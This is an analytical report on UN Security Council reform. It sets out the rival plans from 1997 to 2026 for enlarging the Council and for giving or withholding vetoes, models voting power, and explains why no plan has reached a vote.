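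The United States would not accept a Council that large. According to Inter Press Service, its ambassador, Bill Richardson, said that Washington would allow at most 21 seats, with five new permanent members and no more than one new elected seat. Razali had called this "absurd", and it would have made a two-thirds majority harder to find, since most countries could only hope for an elected seat. African governments wanted two permanent seats with the same powers as the existing ones, but the plan offered them one without a veto. According to the United Nations' *Debate Begins on Reform Options* (1997), Italy complained that the Council would have several classes of permanent member, with elected members as the lowest class, and said that it would never accept third- or fourth-class status.

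### Two-thirds from the first vote

Opponents of new permanent seats also attacked the procedure. Article 108 requires the votes of two-thirds of all members for a Charter amendment, which in 1998 meant 124 of 185. For other important questions, Article 18 requires only two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions don't count. If 50 states had abstained or been absent when the framework was put to a vote, 90 votes would have carried it, slightly less than half of the membership.

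In November 1998 a group including Italy, Pakistan, Egypt and Mexico proposed that any resolution with implications for the Charter should need the Article 108 majority, two-thirds of all members. The United Nations' *United Kingdom Tells General Assembly Procedure Is Unacceptable* (1998) summarises the argument that followed. Pakistan accused the other side of seeking a "quick fix" that could pass with the votes of less than half of the members. Britain and Japan replied that Article 108 covered only amendments. Twenty states, including Germany, Japan, Brazil, Britain, France and the United States, backed a rival text that mentioned two-thirds of the membership only to define "general agreement". Lithuania thought the fear of a quick fix was misplaced, because any new permanent seat would still depend on ratification.

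Lithuania was right about the law, but the opponents had good reason to worry that early votes would build momentum. Four permanent members withheld their support from an amendment in 1963, and all four had ratified it within two years. If the Assembly had approved a framework in 1997 and then elected five countries to fill the seats, governments would have found it much harder to vote no at the third stage, because they would have been rejecting those countries.

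On 23 November the Assembly adopted resolution 53/30 without a vote. *Three-phased approach towards charter amendment* reports that the resolution dropped the claim that Article 108 itself governed every stage but kept the higher majority, so any Assembly decision on Council reform now needs two-thirds of all members. The rival plans of 2005 all faced this threshold. The 1979 item is still on the agenda, with a few words added to its title. The United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council* lists further meetings on it each month from April to June 2026.

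## What do the rival plans for new Council seats propose, and what would they do?

The main plans since the Razali plan of 1997 would all expand the Security Council from 15 seats to between 24 and 27, and give Africa more seats. They differ over whether any new seats should be permanent and whether their holders should have a veto.

### Models A and B

In 2003 Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a High-level Panel of sixteen former ministers, diplomats and officials how the UN should change to deal with new threats to peace. The members couldn't agree on one plan for the Council, so their December 2004 report offered two. Amani Africa's *From Ezulwini to an Equitable World Order*, a briefing note from a research organisation in Addis Ababa, summarises both. Each would have enlarged the Council to 24 seats without creating any new vetoes.

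Model A would have added six permanent seats and three elected ones with the usual two-year terms. Model B would have added eight seats with four-year terms, renewable by election, and one two-year seat, but no permanent seats. Under either model, the panel wanted members to review the Council's composition in 2020.

Both models gave six seats in total to each of four regions (Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Europe, and the Americas), so a region had little reason to prefer one to the other, but individual countries had strong preferences. Germany or India could expect a permanent seat under Model A, while under Model B each would have to win the support of two-thirds of the General Assembly every four years, and Italy or Pakistan could run against them.

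### Three drafts in July 2005

The G4 built on Model A. Their draft resolution, the United Nations' *Security Council reform* (2005), had 27 sponsors, including France. It would have enlarged the Council to 25 by adding six permanent and four elected seats. Africa and Asia would each have received two of the permanent seats, Latin America and the Caribbean one, and the group of Western European and other states one. The draft named no countries, but the four permanent seats outside Africa matched the regions of the G4 members.

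Like Razali, the G4 wanted the Assembly to choose the new permanent members before it voted on the Charter amendment. Countries would have had one week to put their names forward. Within twelve weeks, the Assembly would have held a secret ballot, with further rounds until all six seats were full. Each winner would have needed the votes of two-thirds of all UN members. The vote on the amendment would have followed within two weeks.

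The G4 offered a compromise on the veto. The new permanent members would have the same responsibilities as the old ones, but they could not use a veto until UN members had decided the question at a review fifteen years after the amendments took effect. The draft also called for changes to Articles 108 and 109, the Charter's rules on amendment. Both articles require every permanent member to ratify an amendment, so the changes were presumably meant to keep the new members from blocking further amendments before the review.

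The African Union's draft was shorter and made no such compromise. It followed the *Ezulwini Consensus*, the common position that African governments had adopted earlier in 2005. The draft had 43 African sponsors at the United Nations and would have enlarged the Council to 26 by adding six permanent seats and five elected ones. It distributed the permanent seats among regions as the G4 draft did, but gave their holders a veto from the first day. Africa would also get two of the new elected seats, rather than the one the G4 had offered. The draft included no review and did not specify how many votes the larger Council would need for a decision.

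Uniting for Consensus, the group that opposes new permanent seats, proposed a Council of 25, with the same five permanent members and 20 elected members. The United Nations' *‘Uniting for Consensus’ Group of States Introduces Text on Security Council Reform* quotes the main clauses. A decision would need 15 votes, one more than in the G4's draft. Elected members would still serve two-year terms, but the proposal would lift the Charter's ban on immediate re-election and let each regional group decide whether its members could stand again. Canada's ambassador, Allan Rock, argued that this change gave the African states what they wanted, because they could pick two countries to represent them for as long as they chose.

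The three drafts would have given each region a similar number of seats. Africa, which usually holds three today, would have had six under the G4's draft (two permanent and four elected), six under the Uniting for Consensus draft (all elected) and seven under its own.

For a country with no hope of a permanent seat, the number of elected seats matters more. The 188 UN members without permanent seats now compete for five elected seats a year, so if they took equal turns, each would win a seat about once every 38 years. The wait would fall to about 26 years under the G4 draft, 24 under the African Union draft and 19 under the Uniting for Consensus draft.

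That last figure assumes that nobody is re-elected. If the regional groups instead let six countries stay on indefinitely, the other 182 would share 14 seats and wait 26 years, as under the G4's draft. The two plans would then differ mainly in whether anyone could later vote the six out.

### The plans in 2026

None of the 2005 drafts came to a vote, and the groups behind them have changed their plans only slightly since. The United Nations' *Intergovernmental negotiations on the question of equitable representation* (2026), an automatic transcript of the January meeting, records the G4 asking for a Council of 25 or 26 seats. Six of the new seats would still be permanent, and the extra elected seat in the 26-seat version would go to Africa. At the same meeting, Italy, speaking for Uniting for Consensus, proposed a Council of up to 27 seats. Some elected members would serve terms of three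 to five years and could stand for re-election, much as in the panel's Model B.

African governments had a position on new Council seats for two decades before they had a detailed plan. A committee of ten African heads of state, coordinated by Sierra Leone, leads their campaign. It produced the plan, called the African Model, at a retreat in Freetown in April 2025, according to State House Sierra Leone's *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Renewed Unity And Action* (2026). The African Union's leaders endorsed it in February 2026, and the chairs of the negotiations circulated it on 7 April, according to the United Nations list of documents. Sibi George, an Indian diplomat who welcomed the plan, told the other delegations that it would give the Council 26 members, with more permanent and non-permanent seats, and give all permanent members the same privileges (*India’s Statement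 in the IGN meeting on Security Council reforms*, 2026).

| Plan | Total seats | New permanent seats | Veto for new permanent members | Elected seats | Immediate re-election | Review clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council today | 15 | n/a | n/a | 10 | No | None |
| Model A, 2004 | 24 | 6 | No | 13 | No | In 2020 |
| Model B, 2004 | 24 | None | n/a | 19, eight of them for four years | For the four-year seats | In 2020 |
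| G4, 2005 | 25 | 6 | Not until members decide at the review | 14 | No | After 15 years |
| African Union, 2005 | 26 | 6 | Yes | 15 | No | None |
| Uniting for Consensus, 2005 | 25 | None | n/a | 20 | If the regional group agrees | None |
| G4, 2026 | 25 or 26 | 6 | Not until members decide at the review | 14 or 15 | No | After 15 years |
| African Model, 2026 | 26 | At least 2 for Africa | Yes, while any veto exists | 5 for Africa | Not as a substitute for permanent seats | Africa rejects any that could reopen its seats |
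| Uniting for Consensus, 2026 | Up to 27 | None | n/a | Up to 22 | For seats of three to five years | None beyond the elections |

Another plan, from the L.69 Group, would add six permanent and six elected seats, making 27 in all. Micronesia, a member of the group, says in its *80th Session of the United Nations General Assembly* that a decision would take 15 votes, and asks for an elected seat that small island states would take turns holding. In July 2026 the Arab states said that any enlarged Council must include "a permanent Arab presence", according to the United Nations' *Adopting Several Drafts, General Assembly Decides to Immediately Continue Negotiations*.

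The chairs of the 2026 talks suggested "fixed regional seats" as a possible compromise, but the G4 rejected the idea. Yamazaki (2026), in *Joint G4 Statement by Brazil, Germany, India, and Japan*, argued that a country in such a seat could not count on keeping it, so the seat was effectively another elected one. Malaysia, which also supports new permanent seats, was more open to compromise. It saw merit in "semi-permanent" members elected by the Assembly for longer terms, according to the United Nations transcript of the February meeting.

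### Africa's case

African governments base their claim on what happened in 1945. Only four of the UN's 51 founding members were African (Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa), because European powers still ruled most of the continent. Nigerians and Kenyans, for example, had no government of their own at San Francisco to argue for a seat or against the veto. Africa now has 54 of the 193 members, and the Council spends much of its time on African conflicts. Speaking for all the African members, Sierra Leone's ambassador called the lack of a permanent African seat a historical injustice that reform must put right first (Kanu 2026, *African Group Statement on Second Plenary Meeting on Intergovernmental Negotiations*). The General Assembly had already adopted much the same wording by consensus in 2024, in the Pact for the Future, a declaration on reforming international institutions.

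Africa has 28 percent of the UN's members but 20 percent of the Council's seats. It holds three of the ten elected seats, about its fair share, so the whole shortfall is among the permanent members. The African Union's 2005 draft would have raised Africa's share of the Council to 27 percent, almost the same as its share of UN members.

Kanu also said that Africa was the only region with no permanent member, but Latin America and the Caribbean have none either. The 2005 draft's wording, the only "continent" without a permanent seat, is true if the Americas count as one continent. Africa's history still sets it apart, because most Latin American countries were independent in 1945 and took part in the San Francisco conference, and Roosevelt considered a permanent seat for Brazil.

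African governments say they would rather abolish the veto, but insist that any new permanent members must have it for as long as the old ones do. Bankole Adeoye, the African Union's commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, argued in *Keynote Address on the United Nations Security Council Reform* that a permanent seat without the veto would leave Africa "permanently represented but never equal". According to the UN transcript of the April meeting on the veto, the African Group rejected any plan to settle the membership first and the veto later, which rules out the G4's offer.

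India has taken both sides on whether new permanent members can go without the veto. On 14 April 2026 Brazil told the negotiators, on behalf of all four G4 countries, including India, that new permanent members would not use the veto until after the fifteen-year review. Six days later India, speaking for itself, said that there could be no group of permanent members without the veto, and that "an all or none principle has to be followed." The G4 calls its offer a concession for the sake of agreement and says it shares Africa's view in principle. But its plan would create the group that India ruled out and keep it in place for at least fifteen years.

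African governments also describe an injustice to a whole continent, but under the current Charter a permanent seat belongs to a single country. The African Union wants to choose the two countries itself and then have the Assembly elect them. It has not named them, and Adeoye said it would not discuss the question for now. If the Charter then named Nigeria and South Africa, for example, the African Union would have no legal power to replace either country, even if the other 52 African states thought it represented them badly. An amendment could avoid this by giving the seats to the region and letting the African Union fill them for fixed terms. But a country that could lose its seat this way probably would not have the same standing as France.

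### Would the new permanent members be just as hard to move?

The members of Uniting for Consensus say that new permanent seats would repeat the mistake of 1945. In 2005 Italy's ambassador, Marcello Spatafora, complained that the G4's plan would benefit a "happy few" at the expense of some 180 other members. Colombia recalled that it was one of two countries that voted against the veto at San Francisco. Pakistan and Italy still warn against "new centers of privilege", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan opposes permanent UNSC seats expansion* (2026). The same twelve countries sponsored the group's draft in 2005 and signed its statement in September 2026, which appears in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan among 12 countries opposing new permanent UN Security Council seats* (2026).

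They are right that the change would be hard to undo. If the Assembly elected six permanent members and one of them later went into decline or started a war against its neighbour, removing it would take another Charter amendment. Even without a veto, that member could keep its seat with the help of 64 other states, or of just one of the original five. If the new members could also refuse amendments, as the African Union's draft implies, each could protect its own seat, and the number of countries that could block any future reform by themselves would rise from five to eleven.

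The G4's review clause does less about this than it seems to. It obliges members to review the situation after fifteen years, which would have been in 2022 had the amendments come into force by 2007. But the seats do not expire if members fail to agree. The six new members would stay, still without a veto, because removing them or giving them the veto would take another amendment. This puts most of the pressure on anyone who wants a change, whereas a clause under which the new seats lapsed unless two-thirds of the Assembly renewed them would put pressure on the countries that held them.

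The African Group is warier still about reviews. Kanu said the group would listen to ideas for reviewing the reform as a whole, particularly the Council's working methods, but would not accept any review that might "re-open, dilute, or condition" Africa's seats. This is understandable, since a review that covered only the new seats would leave the five original permanent seats untouched. In April, Italy's ambassador, Giorgio Marrapodi, asked the African states how they would hold permanent members to account without regular elections, and how a lower ratio of elected to permanent members would affect the Council (Marrapodi 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Giorgio Marrapodi*). The Council now has two elected members for every permanent one. The African Union's 2005 draft would lower that ratio to about 1.4, while the Uniting for Consensus draft would have doubled it to four.

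The G4 replies that adding only elected seats would further entrench the original five. The Council would have more temporary members, but the five would still be the only ones with long experience and a guaranteed place. India added that it makes little sense to invoke the equality of states against new permanent members while accepting the old ones. Some of this is self-serving, but the G4 is right that the Uniting for Consensus draft would not have weakened any of the five existing vetoes. The draft called only for "restraint" in using them.

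Marrapodi's group is less critical of the African claim than of the G4's. In 2005 Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said that the G4 countries wanted seats for themselves, whereas African states wanted seats that would represent their region and answer to it. The claims do differ on paper, but the difference would hold in practice only if the Charter gave the African Union some way to recall the countries it had chosen. The only guidance on wording in the African Union's 2005 draft was that members should amend the Charter "accordingly".

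### Could a Council of 25 still make decisions?

Pakistan has also argued that more permanent members would make the Council even more prone to deadlock. One can test part of this objection with a simple model in which each member votes by coin toss.

The present Council has 15 members, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns of yes and no votes. A resolution passes only if all five permanent members vote yes and at least four of the ten elected members join them. The elected members can vote in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. In 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 of these, three or fewer of them vote yes. So the number of patterns that pass a resolution is:

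1,024 − 176 = 848, and 848 / 32,768 = 2.59 percent

Under the G4's draft, before any new vetoes, the five original members and at least nine of the other 20 would have to vote yes. Those 20 can vote in 1,048,576 ways, of which 784,626 include at least nine yes votes. With 25 members there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 patterns in all, which gives:

784,626 / 33,554,432 = 2.34 percent

If all eleven permanent members had the veto, they would all have to vote yes, along with at least three of the 14 elected members. Of the 16,384 ways in which those 14 can vote, 1 + 14 + 91 = 106 fall short:

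(16,384 − 106) / 33,554,432 = 0.05 percent

The same method works for the other two drafts. The African Union gave no threshold, so the table assumes 16 votes out of 26, the smallest number that meets today's three-fifths requirement.

| Council | Members with a veto | Votes needed | Votes needed from members without a veto | Random votes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 9 of 15 | 4 of 10 | 2.59% |
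| G4 draft, before new vetoes | 5 | 14 of 25 | 9 of 20 | 2.34% |
| Uniting for Consensus draft | 5 | 15 of 25 | 10 of 20 | 1.84% |
| G4 draft, if the new members got the veto | 11 | 14 of 25 | 3 of 14 | 0.05% |
| African Union draft, assuming 16 votes | 11 | 16 of 26 | 5 of 15 | 0.05% |

On this measure, enlarging the Council barely affects its ability to decide. The number of vetoes limits the share of random votes that can pass. With five vetoes, the maximum is 1 in 32, or 3.1 percent, which is how often five coin tosses all come up heads. With eleven, it is 1 in 2,048, or 0.05 percent, whatever the voting threshold. Within these limits, the threshold matters more than the Council's size. Both the G4 and Uniting for Consensus drafts have a Council of 25 with five vetoes, and their results differ only because Uniting for Consensus would require one more vote. If a Council of 25 needed only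 13 votes, 2.71 percent of random votes would pass, slightly more than today.

The sociologist James Coleman proposed this measure in 1971 and called it the power of a collectivity to act. A related measure, which the mathematician Lionel Penrose and later the lawyer John Banzhaf developed, is the chance that one member's vote decides the outcome. Studies of Council reform, such as those by Madeleine Hosli and co-authors in 2011 and by Matthew Gould and Matthew Rablen in 2017, consider both how easily the Council can act and how evenly its members share influence.

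An elected member's vote is decisive today when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes. By Penrose's measure, this happens 0.51 percent of the time. The figure would be 0.55 percent under the Uniting for Consensus draft and 0.45 percent under the G4 draft. Until the review in the G4 draft, Germany's vote as a new permanent member would count exactly as much as an elected member's. Germany's only advantage over elected members would be that it never had to leave. That is worth a good deal, since a country that stays builds up expertise and can return favours years later, but it is much less than France has with a permanent seat and a veto.

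If the G4's six new members then got the veto and nobody raised the threshold, the elected members would lose nearly all their influence. A resolution backed by all eleven permanent members would need votes from only three of the 14 elected ones. An elected member's vote would be decisive about once in 215,000 random votes, compared with once in 195 today. Elected members could still block a resolution by themselves, but it would take twelve of the 14, compared with seven of ten today. Small states considering supporting an African veto for reasons of fairness should probably ask for a higher threshold too.

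The coin-toss model leaves out almost everything that governments do before a vote. Diplomats usually bring a resolution to a vote only after redrafting it until they think it will pass, so most resolutions that the Council votes on pass. Members can also abstain, and by long practice a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto.

Suppose instead that each member with a veto independently blocks 2 percent of the drafts that reach a vote, which is a less artificial assumption than coin tosses. Five such members would together block about 10 percent of drafts, and eleven would block about 20 percent. The extra vetoes would roughly double the number of failures, which is bad but much milder than the fiftyfold drop that the coin tosses suggest. The increase may be smaller still, because countries do not vote independently. If Germany only ever opposed drafts that France or the United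 States would have vetoed anyway, its veto would not change any outcomes.

However, vote counts leave out the draft resolutions that nobody submits because a veto is certain. Uniting for Consensus said in April that the mere threat of a veto already shifts the balance in negotiations. The existing permanent members use their vetoes largely to protect themselves and their friends. If India had a veto, the Council would find it very hard to adopt anything on Kashmir that India disliked, and an African permanent member could likewise block resolutions on a war in which it had taken sides. Each new veto might therefore prevent the Council from acting on a few subjects, while hardly affecting its work on the rest.

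## Why has no plan for new permanent seats come to a vote?

The three draft resolutions of July 2005 all lapsed without a vote, mainly because none of them could have won one. The UN had 191 members then, so any decision on Council reform needed 128 votes. African states held 53 of the votes, and the twelve sponsors of the Uniting for Consensus draft held twelve more. Without either group, the most that the G4 draft could get was:

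191 − 53 − 12 = 126 votes

The G4 would have been two votes short even if every other country had supported it, and neither China nor the United States was going to, so it needed a deal with the African Union.

### The deal that fell apart in 2005

The G4 and the African side came close to a joint plan in 2005. On 25 July, the G4's foreign ministers met an African delegation in London and provisionally agreed on a text. The African side would stop insisting on an immediate veto for new permanent members, and the G4 would accept another elected seat, bringing the Council to 26 members.

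African leaders met in Addis Ababa on 4 August to consider the deal. Olusegun Obasanjo, the president of Nigeria and that year's chair of the African Union, urged them to compromise because their own draft had no chance of winning the support of two-thirds of the Assembly. Most of them refused, and the summit kept to the Ezulwini Consensus, including its demand for a veto.

The leaders defended this as a matter of equality, but it also served many of their own interests. Nigeria and South Africa were the favourites for the two African seats, and both wanted a deal. Egypt also hoped for a seat and had reason to fear losing to them. Most of the others had no prospect of a seat, so they lost little by holding out for the veto. It's hard to know how much self-interest mattered, since leaders would have made the same public argument with either motive.

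China and the United States were working against the G4 draft, for nearly opposite reasons. Washington supported a seat for Japan but wanted only "two or so" new permanent members. On 12 July Shirin Tahir-Kheli, the US secretary of state's adviser on UN reform, told the Assembly that it was too early to vote on any expansion plan and asked members to vote against the G4 draft if it came up. China objected above all to a seat for Japan. Its ambassador, Wang Guangya, called the G4 plan dangerous and said China would vote against it. In early August, after meeting the new American ambassador, John Bolton, Wang told reporters that the two governments would work in parallel to stop the plan.

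China and the United States could each block an amendment later by refusing to ratify it. Voting for the G4 draft would have offended Italy, Pakistan or another rival of the candidates, and governments had less reason to do that when one of those two countries would probably block the amendment anyway.

At a summit that September, world leaders endorsed "early reform" of the Council without agreeing on what the reform should be. Brazil, Germany and India submitted their draft again in January 2006. Japan did not join them because it was looking for a version the United States could accept. The draft did not come to a vote this time either.

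### Negotiations without a text

In September 2008 the Assembly moved the subject into intergovernmental negotiations through its decision 62/557. The negotiations began in February 2009 and take place in what the UN calls an informal plenary. Every member can attend and speak, but the meetings cannot adopt anything. The UN says the aim is a solution that can win "the widest possible political acceptance by Member States".

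The decision divided reform into five clusters of issues:

- the categories of membership (permanent, elected or something in between)
- the veto
- regional representation
- the size of an enlarged Council and its working methods
- the Council's relationship with the General Assembly

Uniting for Consensus insists that the clusters be settled together, with nothing agreed until everything is agreed. Almost every government says it wants more elected seats, but under this rule they can't have them until they also agree about the veto. The rule would have blocked the 1963 enlargement, which added elected seats and left the veto alone.

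Each year's talks follow much the same course. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, and delegations give speeches from about January to June. The co-chairs then write an Elements Paper, which lists where they think members agree and disagree. In the summer, the Assembly carries the talks over to its next session. In 2025–26 the delegations held twelve meetings over seven days.

The negotiations have never had a negotiating text, a single draft setting out the competing options for delegates to amend line by line. India points out that other UN negotiations work from one. Opponents reply that members must agree on the main issues first. IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) describes this as a "Catch-22", in which there can be no text without consensus and no progress towards consensus without a text. The Indian news agency blames Uniting for Consensus,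 though many others share that group's position.

Much of the argument is about what "widest possible political acceptance" means. China's diplomats speak of a principle of consensus. India argued on 15 June 2026 that convergence is not the same as unanimity and that a majority view should count, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2026). I think the wording alone supports India's reading, because the Assembly could have written "consensus" and did not. The Charter also lets the Assembly adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote, so a consensus rule would make it harder to start negotiating on a text than to pass one.

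### From the 2015 text to the Pact for the Future

The talks came closest to a text in 2015. Their chair, Courtenay Rattray of Jamaica, sent members a framework document with headings for the five clusters and asked them to fill in their positions. Most did, alone or through a group, but China, Russia and the United States stated their positions in separate letters instead of in the body of the document. That September the Assembly agreed without a vote to carry the document over, and India celebrated the start of negotiations on a text, but those negotiations never began. The next chair drew up new lists of points of agreement instead, though the Assembly still cites the 2015 document in its yearly decision.

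World leaders returned to Council reform in the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024. In the January 2026 talks, Sierra Leone quoted the pact's main passage on the Council, Action 39, which appears in another transcript, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026). Leaders promised to make the Council more representative, to redress the "historical injustice against Africa as a priority", and to improve the representation of Asia and the Pacific and of Latin America and the Caribbean. But they promised only to try harder to agree on the categories of membership and the veto.

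Action 40 of the Pact encouraged states to submit models of a reformed Council, "with a view to developing a consolidated model in the future". The co-chairs would base the consolidated model on the points of agreement in the five clusters and on the models that states had submitted. Members have argued ever since about when the co-chairs can start. Brazil reads the text as letting them start now with whatever agreement and models exist, while Pakistan reads it as requiring members to agree on all five clusters first. Uniting for Consensus also denies that the Pact gave the negotiators any new mandate. Russia distanced itself from the Pact when the Assembly adopted it, and objects to calling the Pact the product of a broad consensus.

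Ten days before the Pact, the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, announced that Washington would support two permanent seats for African countries and an elected seat for small island states, and that it was willing to negotiate a text. The new permanent members would not get the veto. This was a change in US policy, since in 2005 Washington had asked members not to vote on any plan. But African leaders meeting in Addis Ababa that year had rejected permanent seats without an immediate veto, and they did not change their minds.

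### The 2025–26 session

The co-chairs for 2025–26, the ambassadors of Kuwait and the Netherlands, tried to avoid the dispute over permanent seats by proposing "fixed regional seats". *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation*, by the Kuwaiti co-chair, AlBanai (2026), explained that the Council would gain six or seven seats, each belonging to a region, for a total of about 22. The Assembly would elect countries to fill them for longer terms, and a country could be re-elected up to twice. While it held the seat, it would have the same powers as the permanent five, including the veto.

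This idea would have given African countries the veto and Uniting for Consensus regular elections, but each side objected to what the other would gain. The G4 and the L.69 Group said that a seat subject to elections was not permanent, and Pakistan said that extending the veto was neither desirable nor feasible. Egypt worried that once the idea appeared in an Elements Paper it would keep reappearing in later ones, and Russia wanted it left out. Poland, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia were willing to discuss it.

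Delegates also disagreed about how to describe the support for adding seats. The draft Elements Paper said that "a significant number of delegations" wanted more permanent and more elected seats. The G4 wanted the paper to call them a majority, and said that more than 110 states had explicitly supported adding both kinds of seat during the session. Uniting for Consensus replied that many states had not spoken, that others belonged to several groups at once, and that those who wanted new permanent seats did not all want the same kind.

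The last objection is the most serious. Even at face value, 110 is 19 short of the 129 votes a decision needs. The figure almost certainly includes most of Africa's 54 states, which want new permanent members to have the veto immediately. The G4 would make new members wait at least fifteen years. If all 54 states insisted on an immediate veto, a draft on the G4's terms might keep fewer than 60 of the 110.

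The same countries also disagree about how to proceed. The L.69 Group wants the co-chairs to list every position and its supporters in one document, because until then there is "nothing to trade and nothing to amend". The African Group will negotiate on a text only after members agree on the five clusters and on a framework that includes new permanent seats. The table shows the positions of the main groups and the permanent members in June 2026, except for the American entry, which dates from 2024.

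| Group or state | New permanent seats? | Draft a text before agreeing on the main issues? |
|---|---|---|
| G4 | Yes | Yes |
| L.69 Group | Yes | Yes |
| African Group | Yes, with the veto | No |
| Arab Group | Yes, with equal rights | No |
| Uniting for Consensus | No | No |
| France | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
| United States (2024) | Yes, without the veto | Yes |
| Russia | Not for Western countries | Not yet |
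| China | Prefers rotating regional seats | No |

Africa has 54 votes, the Arab states outside Africa have 11, and Uniting for Consensus has 12. Together they have 77, and 65 are enough to deny any proposal a two-thirds majority. Members do not always follow their group's position. South Africa, which is in both the African Group and the L.69 Group, told the June meeting that a text would help members reach consensus, and Namibia also called for one. Still, the G4 would probably lose if it forced a vote on starting from a text, even though most members share its wish for new permanent seats.

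### Where the five permanent members stand

France supports the broadest reform of the five permanent members. In June it backed two permanent seats for Africa, permanent seats for all four G4 countries and a Council of 25, and said that member states should now work from a draft resolution. It is also asking the permanent members to give up the veto voluntarily in cases of mass atrocity, a proposal that 118 states support. Britain supports permanent African representation, more permanent and non-permanent seats, and moving towards negotiations on a text, though it wants more discussion of the African Model first. Neither government endorsed a veto for new members in its June statement.

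Russia is much more guarded. Its delegate said in the Assembly's 2025 debate that the Council must stay compact and that the current permanent members must keep all their powers, including the veto, according to the United Nations' *True Security Council Reform Crucial to Regaining Public Trust*. In June Russia told the negotiators that none of the models was promising enough to be the basis of a deal. It wants members to classify the Western group as overrepresented, which would rule out Germany, and it opposes another seat for Eastern Europe, arguing that most countries there follow NATO and the EU.

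*UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (Global Times, 2026) reports that on 22 October China's ambassador, Fu Cong, opposed rushing into a consolidated model, negotiating on a text before there is a clear consensus, setting "artificial timelines" and reforming in stages. China supports special arrangements for Africa, but Fu called rotating regional seats fairer and more democratic than adding seats in the two existing categories. Fu did not mention that rotating seats would also leave China as the only permanent member from Asia.

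The American position is the least clear. ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026) notes that the offer of two African seats came from the Biden administration. In October 2025, under President Trump, the US representative talked about operational reform, accountability and the choice of the next secretary-general, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for urgent reform of the Security Council* (2025). Those remarks neither repeated nor withdrew the offer.

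At least one permanent member objects to something in each of the main plans for new permanent seats. The G4 plan would give seats to Japan and Germany, but China and Russia object to more seats for developed or Western countries. The African Model would give new permanent members the veto, which the United States refused to extend even when it was offering seats.

### An eighteenth postponement

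On 28 July 2026 the Assembly decided to "immediately continue" the negotiations at its next session, which runs until September 2027. It was the eighteenth time the Assembly had carried the talks over. *General Assembly* (2026), the transcript of that day's meeting, shows the president reading out the dates of all the earlier decisions. The negotiators are to build on the latest Elements Paper, the Pact for the Future and the 2015 document.

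India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, compared the negotiations to a soul passing through births and deaths with no liberation in sight. But *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations* (Pandey, 2026) reported that India joined the consensus to continue them. Blocking the decision would have ended the talks without bringing a permanent seat any closer. China welcomed the postponement and called the talks "the only legitimate platform" for reform, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026).

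Open Magazine's *18 Years of Talks, No Reform* (2026) reports that on 22 September the G4's foreign ministers complained of eighteen years of talks without substantive reform and blamed the Council's failures on its "anachronistic" structure. They welcomed the African Model and again called for more permanent seats. A month later India repeated that all permanent members of an enlarged Council should have equal powers, according to Times of Oman's *India at UN calls for comprehensive Security Council reforms* (2026).

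The Assembly's new president, Khalilur Rahman, intends to lead the reform process, according to a spokesperson quoted in IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026). Razali Ismail wrote his 1997 plan while he was the Assembly's president, so an active president can at least give members a detailed proposal. By early December 2026 no plan had a date for a vote.

### What is holding up a vote?

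Indian diplomats tend to blame the procedure, and it does make delay easy. The 1963 vote forced the permanent members to take a position. In the intergovernmental negotiations nobody has to vote against reform, so a government can praise it every spring and still agree to postpone it every summer.

But the procedure can't be the root of the problem, because the 2005 drafts failed before these negotiations existed. Any member can also bypass it by submitting a draft resolution to the formal Assembly, as the G4 did in 2005. China seems to take that possibility seriously, since in June it warned against threats to start from scratch in the Assembly, and in October it opposed any "alternative platform". The G4 has probably held back because it doesn't think it has the votes. In 2011 it sought support for a short resolution that only endorsed more permanent and elected seats, found about 80 backers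 by its own account, and never asked for a vote.

The membership of Uniting for Consensus clearly reflects regional rivalry. Italy would be left behind if Germany gained a seat, Pakistan if India did, Argentina and Mexico if Brazil did, and South Korea if Japan did. The group's twelve votes are far too few to block anything, so it depends on allies and on rules. Its greatest success was the 1998 resolution that requires two-thirds of all members for any decision on Council reform. Without it, the 110 states that the G4 counts as supporters could approve a framework for reform as long as no more than 55 voted against, though they could not adopt the Charter amendment itself.

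The dispute over the African veto better explains why no plan has come to a vote. Had the London deal held in 2005, the G4 could have lost China, the United States and all of Uniting for Consensus and still had 177 possible votes, 49 more than it needed. Without Africa, it could not have won. The African Union is not solely to blame, because the G4 could have accepted its terms, but that would have lost it votes elsewhere. Chile, for example, supports a larger Council but told the June meeting that more vetoes would cause more paralysis. Any draft therefore loses some supporters of reform, whether or not it includes new vetoes.

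Countries that want permanent seats also hold up the addition of elected seats, the one change that all members claim to accept. At a meeting in June, Romania proposed adding elected seats for the underrepresented regions now and holding a Charter review conference a few years later. India said at the same meeting that adding only elected seats would be "bordering on failure". The G4 and the African Group have good reason to refuse, since the 1965 enlargement added only elected seats and took away much of the pressure for further reform. But their refusal delays seats that small states could otherwise compete for.

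It is harder to establish whether the permanent members are using these obstacles to conceal their own opposition. China opposed the G4 openly in 2005 and again this year. The suspicion fits the others better. France and Britain risk little by supporting Germany, India and an African veto-holder's rivals while no amendment is in sight, and the United States could offer Africa two seats knowing that African governments had already refused them on those terms. This doesn't prove bad faith. All five ratified an amendment in 1965 after the Assembly had voted for it, but it created no new permanent members, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat one that did.

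The obstacles in the Assembly and among the permanent members also make each other worse. African governments would have to give up a principle they have defended since 2005 to pass the G4's amendment, and China might then refuse to ratify it, leaving them without a seat. A credible promise from China and the United States to ratify would make compromise much more attractive, but neither needs to make one while the African Union and the G4 disagree.

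## How did the US Congress delay the IMF's 2010 reform?

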